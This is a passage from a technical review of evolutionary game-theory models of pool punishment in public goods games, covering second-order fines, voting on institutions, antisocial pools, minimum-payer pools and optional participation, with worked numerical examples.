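Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) also rely on this link in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*. They argue that an institution is expensive to set up but cheap to extend, so one body can pursue both kinds of offender. In their game, also fining those who evade the institution's tax raises the payers' shared bill only from 0.45 to 0.50 euros. They chose these figures for the game rather than taking them from a real police force. If finding tax evaders cost as much as finding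 defectors, one fee could still cover both tasks, but it would be larger and the fine would have to rise with it.

This argument assumes that the institution applies its own rules. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment* explicitly assumes that a central authority has sole control of the incentives, which rules out free riders above the second order. If an enforcer kept the money or spared friends, paying into the pool would no longer determine who avoids the fine.

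### Getting started and choosing the rule

Second-order fines protect an established pool, but they do not help rare punishers, who still earn less than the defectors around them. Even with the tenfold fine of the last section and α = 1, punishers must make up 2.5 per cent of a population of cooperators, or 6.1 per cent of a population of defectors, before they can spread. In a population of a million defectors, about 61,000 people would have to start paying into the pool at roughly the same time. An option to stay out of the game or a fund that rewards punishers can improve rare punishers' chances.

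Copying does not explain where the second-order fine comes from either. Suppose some payers want the pool to fine all non-payers, others want it to fine only defectors, and both groups pay the same fee. Neither group is fined, so they earn the same in every mix, and the replicator equation keeps their ratio constant. If each payer decides how their own share of the enforcement is used, the pool keeps out cooperators who do not pay into it only while enough payers favour the wider rule. With α = 1 in the running example, supporters of the wider rule must make up more than a quarter of the population. Their share may fall by chance while there are no such cooperators to fine.

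A collective decision can help with both problems. A binding vote moves the whole group at once, so the group need not pass through mixes of strategies in which punishers do badly. It also lets each member compare the payoff with the pool to the payoff they expect without it. In the running example, the payoff with the pool is 1.3. Members who expect defection without it expect a payoff of 0 and should vote for the pool, while those who expect everyone to cooperate anyway expect 2 and should vote against it.

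Hilbe and colleagues ask why people who are reluctant to fine non-payers themselves would want an authority that does so. In their learning model, a single taxpayer is enough to set up the institution, taxpayers share its cost, and some players contribute only if they see that someone has paid the tax. When payoffs strongly influence whom players copy, second-order fines, which also punish those who do not pay the tax, lead everyone to contribute and pay it, for an average payoff of 0.90 euros per round. Without these fines, about a quarter of the players pay the tax, contributions occur about three quarters of the time, and the average payoff falls to about 0.73 euros. The pool still survives in this weaker form because each player would rather pay for it alone than have no institution. In the accompanying experiment, most groups chose second-order fines when the majority vote was binding.

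*Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* (2022) models individuals who vote for or against a punishment institution, either as a group or by moving to a community that has the rule they prefer. They learn from their own experience and from observing others, with limited memory and information. Costly institutions can be adopted this way, but they become fragile when the group that decides does not match the scale of the public good. Existing experiments largely support the model's main results.

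Suppose many small communities share one large public good and each votes on its own pool. In the running example, a community that votes against the pool and stops contributing saves 1.7 per member and loses almost nothing, because its own contributions are a tiny part of the total. Each community therefore gains by leaving enforcement to the others, so the free-rider problem returns, now between communities. A vote that covers everyone who shares the good removes this incentive.

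Voting can also be costly, and those who vote benefit everyone on their side. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) studies groups of five who vote on how to divide the return from a public good, rather than on fines. When voting is costly, abstention rises, including among cooperators, and support for rules that reward contributors narrows. The effect can differ where low contributors vote more than high contributors, since a small cost then falls first on the low contributors. A pool that depends on regular votes may therefore also face free riding by members who pay the fee but leave the voting to others.

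### Defectors can run a pool too

So far only contributors have paid for fines, but defectors could too. Suppose that some defectors, called antisocial punishers, pay the same fee G into their own pool. Each of them imposes a fine of B on every contributor in the group and a fine of αB on every defector who has not paid into that pool.

If everyone is an antisocial punisher, each earns −G, or −0.7 in the running example, which is worse than universal defection without a pool. A lone defector who refuses to pay into the pool saves G but loses α(N − 1)B in fines, so the antisocial pool is stable against such defectors when α > 0.25, the same condition that protects an ordinary pool from cooperators. A lone cooperator does even worse than the defector, because it pays the heavy fine on contributors. Second-order fines therefore stabilize whichever pool is already common, even one that doesn't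 benefit its members.

Antisocial punishers can also spread among ordinary defectors from a smaller initial share. They need 0.25/α, or 25 per cent at α = 1, while pool punishers need 61 per cent because they pay the contribution as well as the fee, and antisocial punishers pay only the fee. When only the two kinds of punisher are present, pool punishers need 68 per cent to win, since they must make up for both the other side's fines and the cost of contributing.

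Sigmund and colleagues consider antisocial pools less likely than antisocial peer punishment. They cite an experiment in which antisocial punishment became very rare when players could vote beforehand on whom the group might punish. On this view, people who set up a fund would direct it against free riders. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, sees no reason to exclude antisocial pools in advance, since people do punish contributors in many experiments. The voting experiment involved people deliberating about a rule, so it is weak evidence about populations that copy whichever strategies earn higher payoffs.

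### A model with two competing pools

Salahshour also ties fines to the money available. In the running example, two punishers pay 1.4 into the fund whether they inflict 4.2 in fines on three defectors or 1.4 on one. In Salahshour's model, by contrast, each payer puts c′ into a pool, a factor ρ multiplies the total, and the pool spends exactly that amount on fines. A fraction f goes to second-order fines and the rest to first-order fines. Salahshour calls this fraction α, but it is a share of a budget, unlike the α used above.

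Members of a group first play a public goods game in which all share the pot. Contributors can then pay into a prosocial pool and defectors into an antisocial one. For a player whose co-players include P pool punishers, C cooperators, Q antisocial punishers and D defectors, the costs are:

| Strategy | Pays in | Loses to the prosocial pool | Loses to the antisocial pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool punisher | c + c′ | 0 | (1 − f)ρc′Q/(1 + P + C) |
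| Cooperator | c | fρc′P/(1 + C) | (1 − f)ρc′Q/(1 + P + C) |
| Antisocial punisher | c′ | (1 − f)ρc′P/(1 + Q + D) | 0 |
| Defector | 0 | (1 − f)ρc′P/(1 + Q + D) | fρc′Q/(1 + D) |

Offenders share the fine, so each loses more when there are many payers and few offenders. With ρ = 5, f = 0.5 and c′ = 1, a lone defector in a group with eight pool punishers loses 20, while eight defectors who face one pool punisher lose 0.31 each.

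Salahshour uses groups of nine with c = 1, and usually c′ = 1. The four strategies start out equally common, and each of a player's two decisions switches at random with probability 0.001. With f = 0.5 and a small ρ, neither kind of punisher spreads. Defectors win if r is below about 9, the group size, and cooperators win above it, where a player's share of the return on their own contribution exceeds what they put in. With a large ρ, antisocial punishers win if r is low and pool punishers win if r is high. The value of r at which the winner changes falls as ρ rises. In Salahshour's 2020 preprint, *The evolution of punishing institutions*, simulations of 10,000 players agree closely with the equations.

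With ρ = 5, the pools' survival also depends on how the budget is divided. If f is very small, non-payers escape punishment and the pools disappear. The pools also disappear if f is close to 1, because hardly any money is left to deter the other side. Between these extremes, pool punishers need a higher r as f increases, so an intermediate share works best for them. In the earlier model, by contrast, a larger second-order fine always helps because it doesn't reduce the fine on defectors.

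The payoffs explain much of this pattern. A population of pool punishers resists cooperators if fρ(N − 1) > 1, and resists defectors if

(1 − f)ρ(N − 1)c′ > k + c′.

With r = 5, ρ = 5 and c = c′ = 1, both conditions hold if f lies between about 0.03 and 0.96. An antisocial population resists non-paying defectors under the same condition, fρ(N − 1) > 1, which does not involve c′. If c′ is very small, the fine on defectors no longer offsets the contribution k they save, so the prosocial pool fails while the antisocial one remains stable. This agrees with Salahshour's finding that too small a c′ favours antisocial punishment, and that pool punishers do best when c′ is comparable to c.

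Salahshour concludes that punishment and cooperation can evolve together in a well-mixed population without any further mechanism. Salahshour also finds that, for r below the group size, universal defection, antisocial punishment and pool punishment are all stable, so the outcome depends heavily on the starting mix. If the population starts with a quarter of each strategy, both pools have payers from the outset. With ρ = 5 and f = 0.5, a cooperator then loses 2.25 on average to second-order fines, more than the fee of 1 that would have avoided them. The model therefore shows how pools can grow once they are common, but not how the first few payers survive.

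The outcome also depends on the copying rule. Players in this model copy another player with a probability proportional to the exponential of that player's payoff in a single group, so a few very high payoffs have a large effect. At the equal start, antisocial punishers earn k more on average than pool punishers, whatever ρ is. Under a replicator equation based on average payoffs, they would grow faster at first whenever r is below 9. The exponential rule can reverse this. With r = 5, ρ = 5 and f = 0.5, the average exponential payoff at the start is 1.72 for pool punishers and 1.26 for antisocial punishers, even though antisocial punishers earn 0.44 more on average. In a group with many contributors, both types receive a large return, but pool punishers pay a small fine and antisocial punishers pay a large one, so pool punishers have more of the very high payoffs.

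The same feature may explain why pools fail when c′ is large. At the equal start, about one non-payer in ten meets no payer on the same side and so avoids the second-order fine. The exponential rule gives these players great weight, whereas payers always lose c′.

Salahshour also considers pools that return unspent money. If a group contains nobody to fine, the payers divide the fund among themselves. Punishment then spreads at a lower ρ, and even at f = 0, because the refund rewards those who pay. Second-order fines can even hinder punishment, since pool punishers need a higher r as f rises.

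This result depends on a generous refund. The pool multiplies the money by ρ before returning it, so with ρ = 5 a payer in a group without offenders puts in 1 and gets back 5. With r = 5, nine pool punishers earn 8 each, twice what nine cooperators earn without a pool. It is plausible that a small fee could do an offender much more harm than the fee itself, as a high ρ implies, but it is hard to see how the same fee could turn into five times as much income. If the pool returned only what the members had paid, pool punishers would earn the same as cooperators when there are no defectors. Pool punishment would then have the same weakness as peer punishment, in which nothing restores the punishers' share after each wave of defectors has reduced it.

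## The pool needs a minimum number of payers, who share its cost

In the standard model, one pool punisher is enough to start fining people, and each additional one raises the fines. In a group of 50 with B = 0.7, a lone defector among 49 punishers would lose 34.3, more than eleven times the most anyone could get from the public good, which is 3 when r = 3 and c = 1. A real police force can't run on one person's taxes, and the fine for theft doesn't rise each time someone else starts paying tax. Bianca Ishikawa and José Fontanari change the pool in both respects in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*.

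### Fixed fines and a shared bill

In their version, a group's pool works only if at least K_m of its N members pay into it. Every defector in the group then loses a fixed amount β, and every cooperator loses αβ, however many members pay. Running the pool costs γK_m in total, which the payers split equally. If fewer than K_m members pay, each payer still loses γ, but the group has no fines. (In the peer punishment models, β and γ stood for the fine and its cost to one punisher. Here β is the whole fine and γ the most that a payer can lose to the pool.)

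In a group of 50 with K_m = 10 and γ = 1.5, a working pool costs 15. If nine members pay, each loses 1.5 and the pool doesn't work. A tenth payer makes it work, at the same loss of 1.5 each. The loss per payer falls to 0.5 with 30 payers and 0.3 if all 50 pay.

The fixed fine corrects what this literature calls overpunishment, and the minimum prevents a single payer from running the pool alone. In the standard model, 50 payers together pay five times as much as ten, and the fines are heavier. With a fixed fine, the extra money would have no effect, so each new payer instead reduces what the others pay. As in the standard model, members pay even when there is nobody to fine.

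The pool's upkeep is the same however many offenders the group has, a simplification that suits the cost of keeping a court open better than the cost of trying cases. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) instead assumes that the cost rises with the number of defectors. In its model, a single punisher is enough to impose a fixed fine on every defector, but the punishers must pay for all the fines, so a lone punisher among n − 1 defectors pays for n − 1 fines. Players share the duty of punishing at random, and a well-mixed population then ends with either full cooperation or full defection.

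### Payoffs in very large groups

Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that sanctioning institutions make sense mainly in large communities, so they let N grow while K_m stays a fixed fraction ζ of it. The number of punishers in a random group differs from Nz by an amount of order √N, which is a negligible fraction of a very large group. Every group therefore has nearly the same share of punishers as the population, and either all groups have a working pool or none do. Everyone receives rc(x + z) from the public good and loses the following:

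| Strategy | Punishers below ζ | Punishers above ζ |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | c | c + αβ |
| Defector | 0 | β |
| Pool punisher | c + γ | c + γζ/z |

The model uses the others-only rule, but this choice hardly matters here because, for a fixed r, any return on a player's own contribution approaches zero as the group grows.

When everyone pays, z = 1 and each punisher loses c + γζ. A lone cooperator would lose c + αβ instead, and a lone defector would lose β. A population of punishers therefore resists both if

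γζ < αβ and c + γζ < β.

These conditions have the same form as those for fines that grow with the number of punishers, with γζ, the upkeep per head when all pay, replacing the fee. Without a second-order fine, α is zero and the condition on cooperators can't hold. Cooperators then gain on punishers at the rate γζ/z, which rises as punishers become rarer because each remaining punisher pays a larger share of the upkeep. With γ = 1 and ζ = 0.3, the rate is 0.3 when nearly everyone pays and 0.6 when half do.

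Universal defection is stable for all parameter values, as in the standard model. In models of punishment, the outcome often depends on the starting mix of strategies. For example, in *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026), which also uses the replicator equation, cooperators in a well-mixed population under uniform punishment succeed only if their starting share exceeds an unstable threshold.

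### How many payers it takes

Suppose there are no cooperators. Below ζ, punishers lose c + γ more than defectors and die out. Above ζ, they do better than defectors if c + γζ/z < β, that is, if z > γζ/(β − c). They therefore win if their starting share exceeds the larger of

ζ and γζ/(β − c).

With c = 1, γ = 1 and ζ = 0.3, a fine of 1.5 gives 0.3/0.5, so punishers need to make up 60 per cent of the population. With a fine of 3, the formula gives 15 per cent, but punishers still need 30 per cent because the pool does not operate below that share. By the same reasoning, the minimum share of punishers against cooperators, rather than defectors, is the larger of ζ and γζ/(αβ).

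| Fine β | Needed against defectors only | Against cooperators only, α = 0.25 | Against cooperators only, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 30% |

In a pool with a minimum number of payers, a heavier fine stops making defectors easier to beat once β reaches c + γ, here 2. Beyond that point, a heavier fine can't make up for having fewer payers. In the standard model, by contrast, a fine ten times as large lowered the corresponding threshold from 61 to 6 per cent.

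Ishikawa and Fontanari's payoff formulas imply that when γ < β − c, the region from which punishers win still exists, and its boundary lies at ζ. The fines start abruptly there, so defectors go from earning more than punishers to earning less without the two payoffs ever being equal. Ishikawa and Fontanari write instead that the region vanishes, because the payoffs are never equal.

If αβ is also at least γ, the boundary lies at ζ whatever the mix of the other two strategies. In very large groups with β = 3 and α = 0.5, punishers who start at 31 per cent of the population take over, whether the rest are defectors, cooperators or a mixture.

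When second-order fines are weaker, the outcome depends on the mix of cooperators and defectors, and cooperators can do more harm to punishers than defectors do. Ishikawa and Fontanari give an example with groups of 50, K_m = 10, c = 1, γ = 1.5, β = 3 and α = 0.2. Punishers need about 23 per cent of the population to beat defectors alone and 50 per cent to beat cooperators alone. If the population starts with 25 per cent punishers, 10 per cent cooperators and the rest defectors, the punishers win. If it starts with 25 per cent punishers but 30 per cent cooperators, everyone ends up defecting.

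The fines quickly reduce the defectors in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether punishers or cooperators replace them. Cooperators earn more than punishers until punishers pass 50 per cent, so until then the ratio of punishers to cooperators falls. If cooperators outnumber punishers at the start, punishers can never reach 50 per cent, because they would first have to catch up with the cooperators. Cooperators therefore replace the punishers, the pool stops working, and the few remaining defectors spread. With only 10 per cent cooperators at the start, punishers pass 50 per cent before cooperators catch up with them.

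### Group size and cost sharing

The share of punishers in a small group can differ greatly from their share in the population, so the boundary at ζ is no longer sharp. This can help or hurt punishers. For c = 1 and β = 3, the table gives the share of punishers needed to beat defectors when there are no cooperators, both in groups of 10 that need two payers and in very large groups that need 20 per cent.

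| Upkeep γ | Groups of 10 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 20% |
| 4 | 43% | 40% |

When upkeep is low, punishers can win even if most groups have no working pool. At 15 per cent punishers, a defector in a group of 10 has about a 40 per cent chance of meeting at least two, and the expected fine of 1.2 already covers the cost of contributing and paying for the pool. In a very large group, the chance would be practically zero. When upkeep is high, punishers need more than ζ of the population, and small groups hurt them because some fall short of the minimum by chance. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that the gap between the threshold against cooperators and its large-group value of ζ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the gap requires groups four times as large. Group size has no effect on the two stability conditions as long as K_m/N stays the same.

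Cost sharing matters most for moderate fines. Without it, every punisher would lose c + γ, and a population of punishers could resist defectors only if the fine β exceeded c + γ. In the example with c = 1, γ = 1 and ζ = 0.3, the fine would have to exceed 2 instead of 1.3. A fine of 1.5 would then never protect the pool, but with sharing it does so once punishers make up 60 per cent of the population. With a fine of 3, the threshold against defectors in very large groups is 30 per cent with or without sharing, but sharing raises each member's payoff in a population of punishers from 1 to 1.7 when r = 3.

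Neither the minimum nor the shared cost makes it easier to start a pool from nothing. In the standard model, even a lone punisher imposes some fines, but here the first payers usually impose none. If 2 per cent of the population pays and groups of 50 need ten payers, a defector's chance of being in a group with a working pool is about one in 24 million. Refunding the payers whenever a group falls short would not solve this, because they would then earn the same as cooperators, who earn less than defectors when there are no fines.

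### When chance lets the cooperators win

Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulate finite populations of 100 to 20,000 players. The players copy one another under a rule that leads to the replicator equation as the population grows. With 10,000 players, the simulations follow the equation closely unless the starting mix is near the boundary between two outcomes. In four runs that began almost exactly on the boundary, with 25 per cent punishers and about 11 per cent cooperators, punishers took over twice, cooperators once and defectors once.

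The second-order fine is too weak when α = 0.05 and the other values are as before, because cooperators then lose 0.15 in fines, less than the 0.3 that each punisher pays when everyone pays. Under the replicator equation, every start that includes all three strategies then leads to universal defection. But in simulations that began with half the population as punishers, cooperators often took over completely, and punishers never did. Cooperators were very likely to take over in small populations, and also in large ones if they were rare at the start.

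Cooperators do well when they start out rare because they take a long time to replace the punishers, and the defectors die out in the meantime. When nearly everyone pays, cooperators gain on punishers at a rate of only 0.15, while defectors fall behind punishers at a rate of 1.7. Starting with a tenth as many cooperators delays their takeover by about 15 units of time, during which the share of defectors shrinks by a further factor of more than a hundred billion. In the equation, even that tiny share recovers once the pool has gone. In a population of 20,000, the last defector has switched long before then, and imitation can't bring back a strategy that nobody uses.

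The starting share of cooperators needed to make their win virtually certain falls slowly with the population size M, roughly in proportion to M^(−0.15). In a population of 10,000, the share is 5 per cent. If the same relationship holds for a million players, it is 2.5 per cent. The share shrinks towards zero as M grows, but the number of cooperators it represents rises, in this case from 500 to about 25,000.

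For any fixed starting mix, the equation's prediction is right once the population is large enough. The simulations show that this can take a very large population, because it must still contain some defectors when they are rarest, and under the equation their share can fall far below one in a million before it recovers. If the starting mix has a smaller share of cooperators in larger populations, the prediction can fail at every size.

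A population that cooperators have taken over is also vulnerable to defection, because without a pool a single defector who arrives by error or immigration can spread unpunished. Chance therefore delays universal defection only while no one defects, and it does not preserve the pool or, in the long run, the contributions.

### Moderate fines can be enough

Dercole, Della Rossa and Papadopoulos (2013), in *Overpunishing is not necessary to fix cooperation in voluntary public goods games*, had already argued that fines need not grow with the number of punishers. In their model, a defector risks one fixed penalty per round, and the punishers share the cost of imposing it. They derive the replicator dynamics for cooperators, defectors, punishers and players who stay out of the game, and find results "qualitatively equivalent" to those with fines proportional to the number of punishers.

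The running example shows why this is plausible. There, punishers need 61 per cent of the population to beat defectors, and a defector surrounded by four punishers loses 2.8. Now suppose that a defector loses a fixed 1.75 if the group has any punishers, however many, while punishers still pay a fee of 0.7 each. The threshold is then 59 per cent. Defectors save only 1.7 by not contributing and not paying the fee, so any fine beyond that is unnecessary once they are sure to face it. The fixed fine has to exceed 1.7 by some margin, though, because some groups contain no punishers.

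Ishikawa and Fontanari keep the fixed fine and shared cost from Dercole and colleagues' model but change when punishers pay. In Dercole and colleagues' model, one punisher is enough to run the pool, and punishers pay nothing if there is nobody to punish. Like the peer punishers of earlier sections, they earn as much as cooperators once defectors have gone. Ishikawa and Fontanari's punishers must pay for the pool's upkeep even then, so the pool can survive only with a second-order fine. These punishers must also start out numerous, because everyone has to take part. Dercole and colleagues let players abstain, and punishers can invade when few people are taking part.

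## Players may stay out of the game

In the compulsory game, a population of defectors earns nothing, and nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Outside the laboratory, many people can also choose not to take part. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, illustrate this with a stag hunt that Jean-Jacques Rousseau described in 1755. Each hunter gains by leaving the work to the others and joining only for dinner, but if everyone does this there is no dinner. A hunter can also leave the party and catch a hare alone.

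Non-participants in the model stay out of the game and earn a fixed income s. This is more than each player earns in a group of defectors and less than each earns in a group of cooperators, so 0 < s < c(r − 1). A player who wants to play but finds no partner also earns s. In the running example I set s = 1, halfway between 0 and 2.

### Three strategies that replace one another

Without punishers, the remaining three strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Defectors beat cooperators, as in the compulsory game. Non-participants beat defectors because they earn 1 while defectors earn 0. Cooperators beat non-participants because two cooperators are enough for a game and earn 2 each. The edges of the triangle therefore form a heteroclinic cycle, a loop that runs from one pure population to the next.

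What happens inside the triangle depends on who shares the pot. Let w be the share of non-participants, g the chance that a willing player finds at least one partner, and u the share of contributors among those who take part:

g = 1 − w^(N − 1), u = (x + z)/(1 − w).

Under the others-only rule and without punishers, the payoffs are

P_w = s for a non-participant,

P_x = s + g[c(ru − 1) − s] for a cooperator,

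P_y = P_x + gc for a defector.

Defectors earn more than cooperators in every mix, so u always falls. In the running example, participants on average earn more than non-participants as long as u is above one half. Participation therefore grows at first and shrinks once most participants defect. Dividing the equation for w by the equation for u removes both g and time, and the solution is

w/(1 − w) = a/[u(1 − u)],

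where the starting mix sets the constant a. As u approaches zero, the right-hand side grows without limit, so w approaches 1 and everyone stays out. Followed backwards in time, u approaches 1 and w again approaches 1. Every path thus leaves the all-non-participant corner and returns to it, as Sigmund and colleagues also report.

The table follows one such path from a start with 90 per cent non-participants, 9.9 per cent cooperators and 0.1 per cent defectors.

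| Cooperators among participants | Non-participants | Cooperators | Defectors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.03 |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 5% | 1.38 |
| 75% | 32% | 51% | 17% | 1.34 |
| 50% | 26% | 37% | 37% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 32% | 17% | 51% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.62 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.97 |

The population gains from cooperation as it moves away from the state where everyone stays out, and loses about as much on the way back. It then remains near that state, although a few new cooperators, appearing by error while defectors are scarce, would start another cycle.

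### When all participants share the pot

If contributors get back part of their own money, contributing is profitable in small enough groups. With r = 3, those groups are pairs, which are common when most people stay out. In groups drawn from five players, cooperators earn more than defectors on average once non-participants exceed 46 per cent of the population.

Within any single group, defectors still earn more than cooperators. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, explain this apparent contradiction, an example of Simpson's paradox, with two groups of ten and r = 5. One group has eight cooperators, who earn 3 each, and two defectors, who earn 4 each. The other has two cooperators, who earn 0, and eight defectors, who earn 1 each. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in both groups, yet cooperators average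 2.4 overall and defectors only 1.6, because most cooperators are in the better group.

The population now has a rest point with all three strategies, which in the example is 46 per cent non-participants and 27 per cent each of cooperators and defectors. When non-participants are above 46 per cent and most participants cooperate, cooperators gain on defectors and people join the game. Once non-participants fall below 46 per cent, defectors gain on cooperators. When defectors outnumber cooperators, people start to leave, and eventually groups are small enough for cooperators to recover.

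The population moves in closed loops around the rest point because a certain quantity stays constant along each path. The rates of change of u and w are each a function of u times a function of w, so this quantity can be found by dividing one equation by the other and integrating. A disturbance moves the population to another loop, where it stays.

All this requires r > 2. A contributor in a pair gets back r/2 of their own contribution, so when r ≤ 2, contributors have no advantage even in the smallest group. The paths then leave the all-non-participant corner and return to it, as under the others-only rule.

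On average, players earn no more by cycling than by staying out of the game. Over a closed loop, each strategy's share ends where it began, so its growth rate averages zero, and all three strategies must earn the same on average. Non-participants always earn s, so everyone averages s. Hauert and colleagues compare the players to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. With s = 1, this average is still better than the 0 that everyone earns after the compulsory game has collapsed.

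De Silva, Hauert and colleagues (2009) report in *Freedom, enforcement, and the social dilemma of strong altruism* that they switched to the others-only rule because a colleague called it a "sleight of hand" to rely on groups so small that the dilemma disappears. The models with pool punishers below use both rules.

### Pool punishers without second-order fines

Pool punishers in the optional game pay the fee only if they find a partner. Under the others-only rule,

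P_z = P_x − gG,

and defectors lose (N − 1)Bz in fines, as before. Punishers earn less than cooperators in every mix, so no rest point has all four strategies.

Sigmund and colleagues find that every start with all four strategies ends with everyone staying out. The argument from the compulsory game explains why, provided that we measure time so that a willing player expects one game per unit. The ratio of punishers to cooperators again shrinks at the constant rate G, and the average fine per game is at most (N − 1)B times the punishers' share of the participants, so defectors eventually replace the cooperators too. But in the optional game, once nearly all participants are defectors, they earn less than s and people leave.

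Along the edges, the option to stay out adds a second loop. If

c(r − 1) − G > s,

a population of punishers earns more than non-participants, so punishers can replace non-participants, cooperators replace punishers, defectors replace cooperators and non-participants replace defectors. In the running example the condition holds, with 1.3 against 1. If the fee were above 1, punishers would lose to non-participants and the loop would not exist. Mixed populations do not keep going round either loop, though, because under the others-only rule they return to the all-non-participant corner.

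### Pool punishers with second-order fines

If the pool fines cooperators as heavily as defectors (α = 1), cooperators earn gc less than defectors in every mix and disappear, leaving punishers, defectors and non-participants. Sigmund and colleagues find that the population then ends up as either all punishers or all non-participants, depending on the starting mix. The all-punisher outcome requires c(r − 1) − G > s, as well as the two conditions that protect the pool in the compulsory game. In the running example, each player earns 1.3 in the all-punisher outcome and 1 in the all-non-participant outcome.

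The boundary between the two regions contains an unstable rest point, with 60 per cent punishers, 7 per cent defectors and 33 per cent non-participants. From there, a few more punishers can move the population towards the pool, while a few more defectors can move it towards staying out.

Non-participants make the punishment pool harder to establish because they shrink the groups. A defector in a pair meets at most one punisher and so loses at most 0.7, but saves 1.7 by paying neither the contribution nor the fee. The table shows what share of participants must be punishers before punishers earn more than defectors.

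| Non-participants in the population | Punishers needed among participants |
|---|---|
| 0% | 61% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 40% | 99% |
| above 41% | no share is enough |

Suppose the population has no cooperators and starts with 99 per cent non-participants, 1 per cent punishers and a trace of defectors. Punishers gain on non-participants at a rate of only 0.3 per game, so they need about 16 games to bring participation to 59 per cent, where fines start to outweigh what defectors save. Meanwhile the number of defectors per punisher grows by a factor of roughly 200,000. Punishers therefore win from this start only if there are almost no defectors. A finite population can lose its last defector by chance, which is one reason optional participation helps punishers much more in finite populations.

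A population that starts with a quarter of each strategy also ends with everyone staying out. The ratio of punishers to defectors can rise only if punishers make up at least 61 per cent of the participants, which requires more than 1.5 punishers per defector. The ratio starts at one, so it only falls.

### Why rare punishers cannot join the cycle

When all participants share the pot and r exceeds 2, a population without punishers cycles forever. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* uses an argument about averages over time to show that rare punishers cannot invade this cycle, even if cooperators do well in small groups at some point in it.

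The logarithm of a strategy's share changes at the rate by which the strategy's payoff exceeds the population average. For cooperators,

d(ln x)/dt = P_x − P̄.

After one full loop, x is back where it started, so the average of P_x − P̄ over the loop is zero. A rare punisher joins groups with the same make-up as those that cooperators join, gets the same return from the pot and pays the fee whenever a game takes place. For punishers, therefore,

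d(ln z)/dt = P_z − P̄ = (P_x − P̄) − gG.

The bracket averages zero over the loop, leaving −G times the average chance of a game. Punishers may gain when cooperators are well ahead of the population average, but they lose more during the rest of the loop.

At the rest point of the example, 46 per cent of players stay out and g is 0.95. With G = 0.7, rare punishers decline there at a rate of 0.67, which halves their share in about one unit of time. Neither heavier fines nor second-order fines change this, because total fines are proportional to z and therefore negligible while punishers are rare.

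If punishers start out common, second-order fines can still protect them. *Voluntary rewards* therefore finds that the shared-by-all game leads either to a population of pool punishers or to endless cycling among cooperators, defectors and non-participants. Without second-order fines, only the cycling occurs, because the ratio of punishers to cooperators falls in every mix of strategies.

Rare peer punishers, whose cost depends on how many defectors they meet, fail for the same reason. With γ = 0.7, a peer punisher at the rest point pays about 0.75 more than a cooperator, slightly more than the pool punisher's expected fee. In *Punishing and abstaining for public goods*, Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2006) find that with peer punishment the population reaches either a mix of peer punishers and cooperators or an oscillation without punishers. They presented this result against an earlier claim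 that punishment would eventually take over if players could abstain. De Silva and colleagues find a similar division for peer punishment under the others-only rule, with universal non-participation instead of the oscillation.

The fee is the obstacle for pool punishers, as a comparison with two other models shows. In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013), an institution imposes the penalties, so no group of players has to compete while paying for them. If the penalties are large enough to make both cooperation and defection stable in the compulsory game, cooperation always wins in the optional one. Non-participants displace the defectors, cooperators displace the non-participants, and the penalties then stop defectors from returning.

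*Sanctions as honest signals* (2014) does use pool punishment, and some of its players are opportunists, who contribute only under the threat of punishment. No single strategy is stable in this model, because cooperators can invade a population of pool punishers, but a mix of pool punishers and opportunists is stable. In the running example, suppose that fines are 1.5 per punisher and that opportunists contribute whenever their group has a punisher. A punisher's co-players then all contribute, so the punisher always earns 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 in a group with a punisher and 0 in a group without one. The two strategies earn the same when punishers make up 23 per cent of the population. If punishers become rarer, more groups have no punisher and opportunists earn less. Cooperators, defectors and non-participants would all earn less than 1.3 in this mix, so the pool lasts without second-order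 fines. The time-average argument does not apply here, because a punisher's presence changes how the co-players behave.

### Who can leave, and at what price

Optional participation helps only if people who stay out of the game also go without its benefit. De Silva and colleagues concede that "public goods game" is a misleading name for their model, since nobody can be excluded from a true public good. If non-participants still enjoyed the benefit, a single non-participant among pool punishers in the running example would earn 4 (the income of 1 plus 3 from the others' contributions), while each punisher would earn 1.3. The pool could then survive only by fining non-participants too. *Voluntary rewards* adds that people can hardly opt out of problems such as climate change, and therefore gives more weight to results for compulsory participation.

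The size of the income also matters. In *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, a commentary on a finite-population model with peer punishment, Boyd and Mathew (2007) credited solitary non-participants with allowing punishers to spread when rare. In *When does optional participation allow the evolution of cooperation?*, Mathew and Boyd (2009) examined how far this result extends, using models that also have peer punishment. They varied how output grows with the number of contributors, whether one person's use of the good leaves less for others, and whether opting out yields a higher or lower payoff than free riding. They concluded that the result depends on special assumptions about payoffs and does not follow from optional participation in general.

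Two of these assumptions also matter without any punishers. If s were below 0, living alone would be worse than belonging to a group of defectors, so non-participants could not displace defectors and universal defection would again be stable. Dividing the pot matters because it makes small groups as productive per head as large ones. Suppose instead that each contribution of 1 gives every participant 0.6, regardless of group size, as a lighthouse serves ten ships as well as one. Five contributors still earn 2 each, as in the standard game with r = 3, but two contributors earn only 0.2 each, less than the 1 they would earn alone. Rare cooperators then cannot spread among non-participants, and the cycle stops with everyone staying out.

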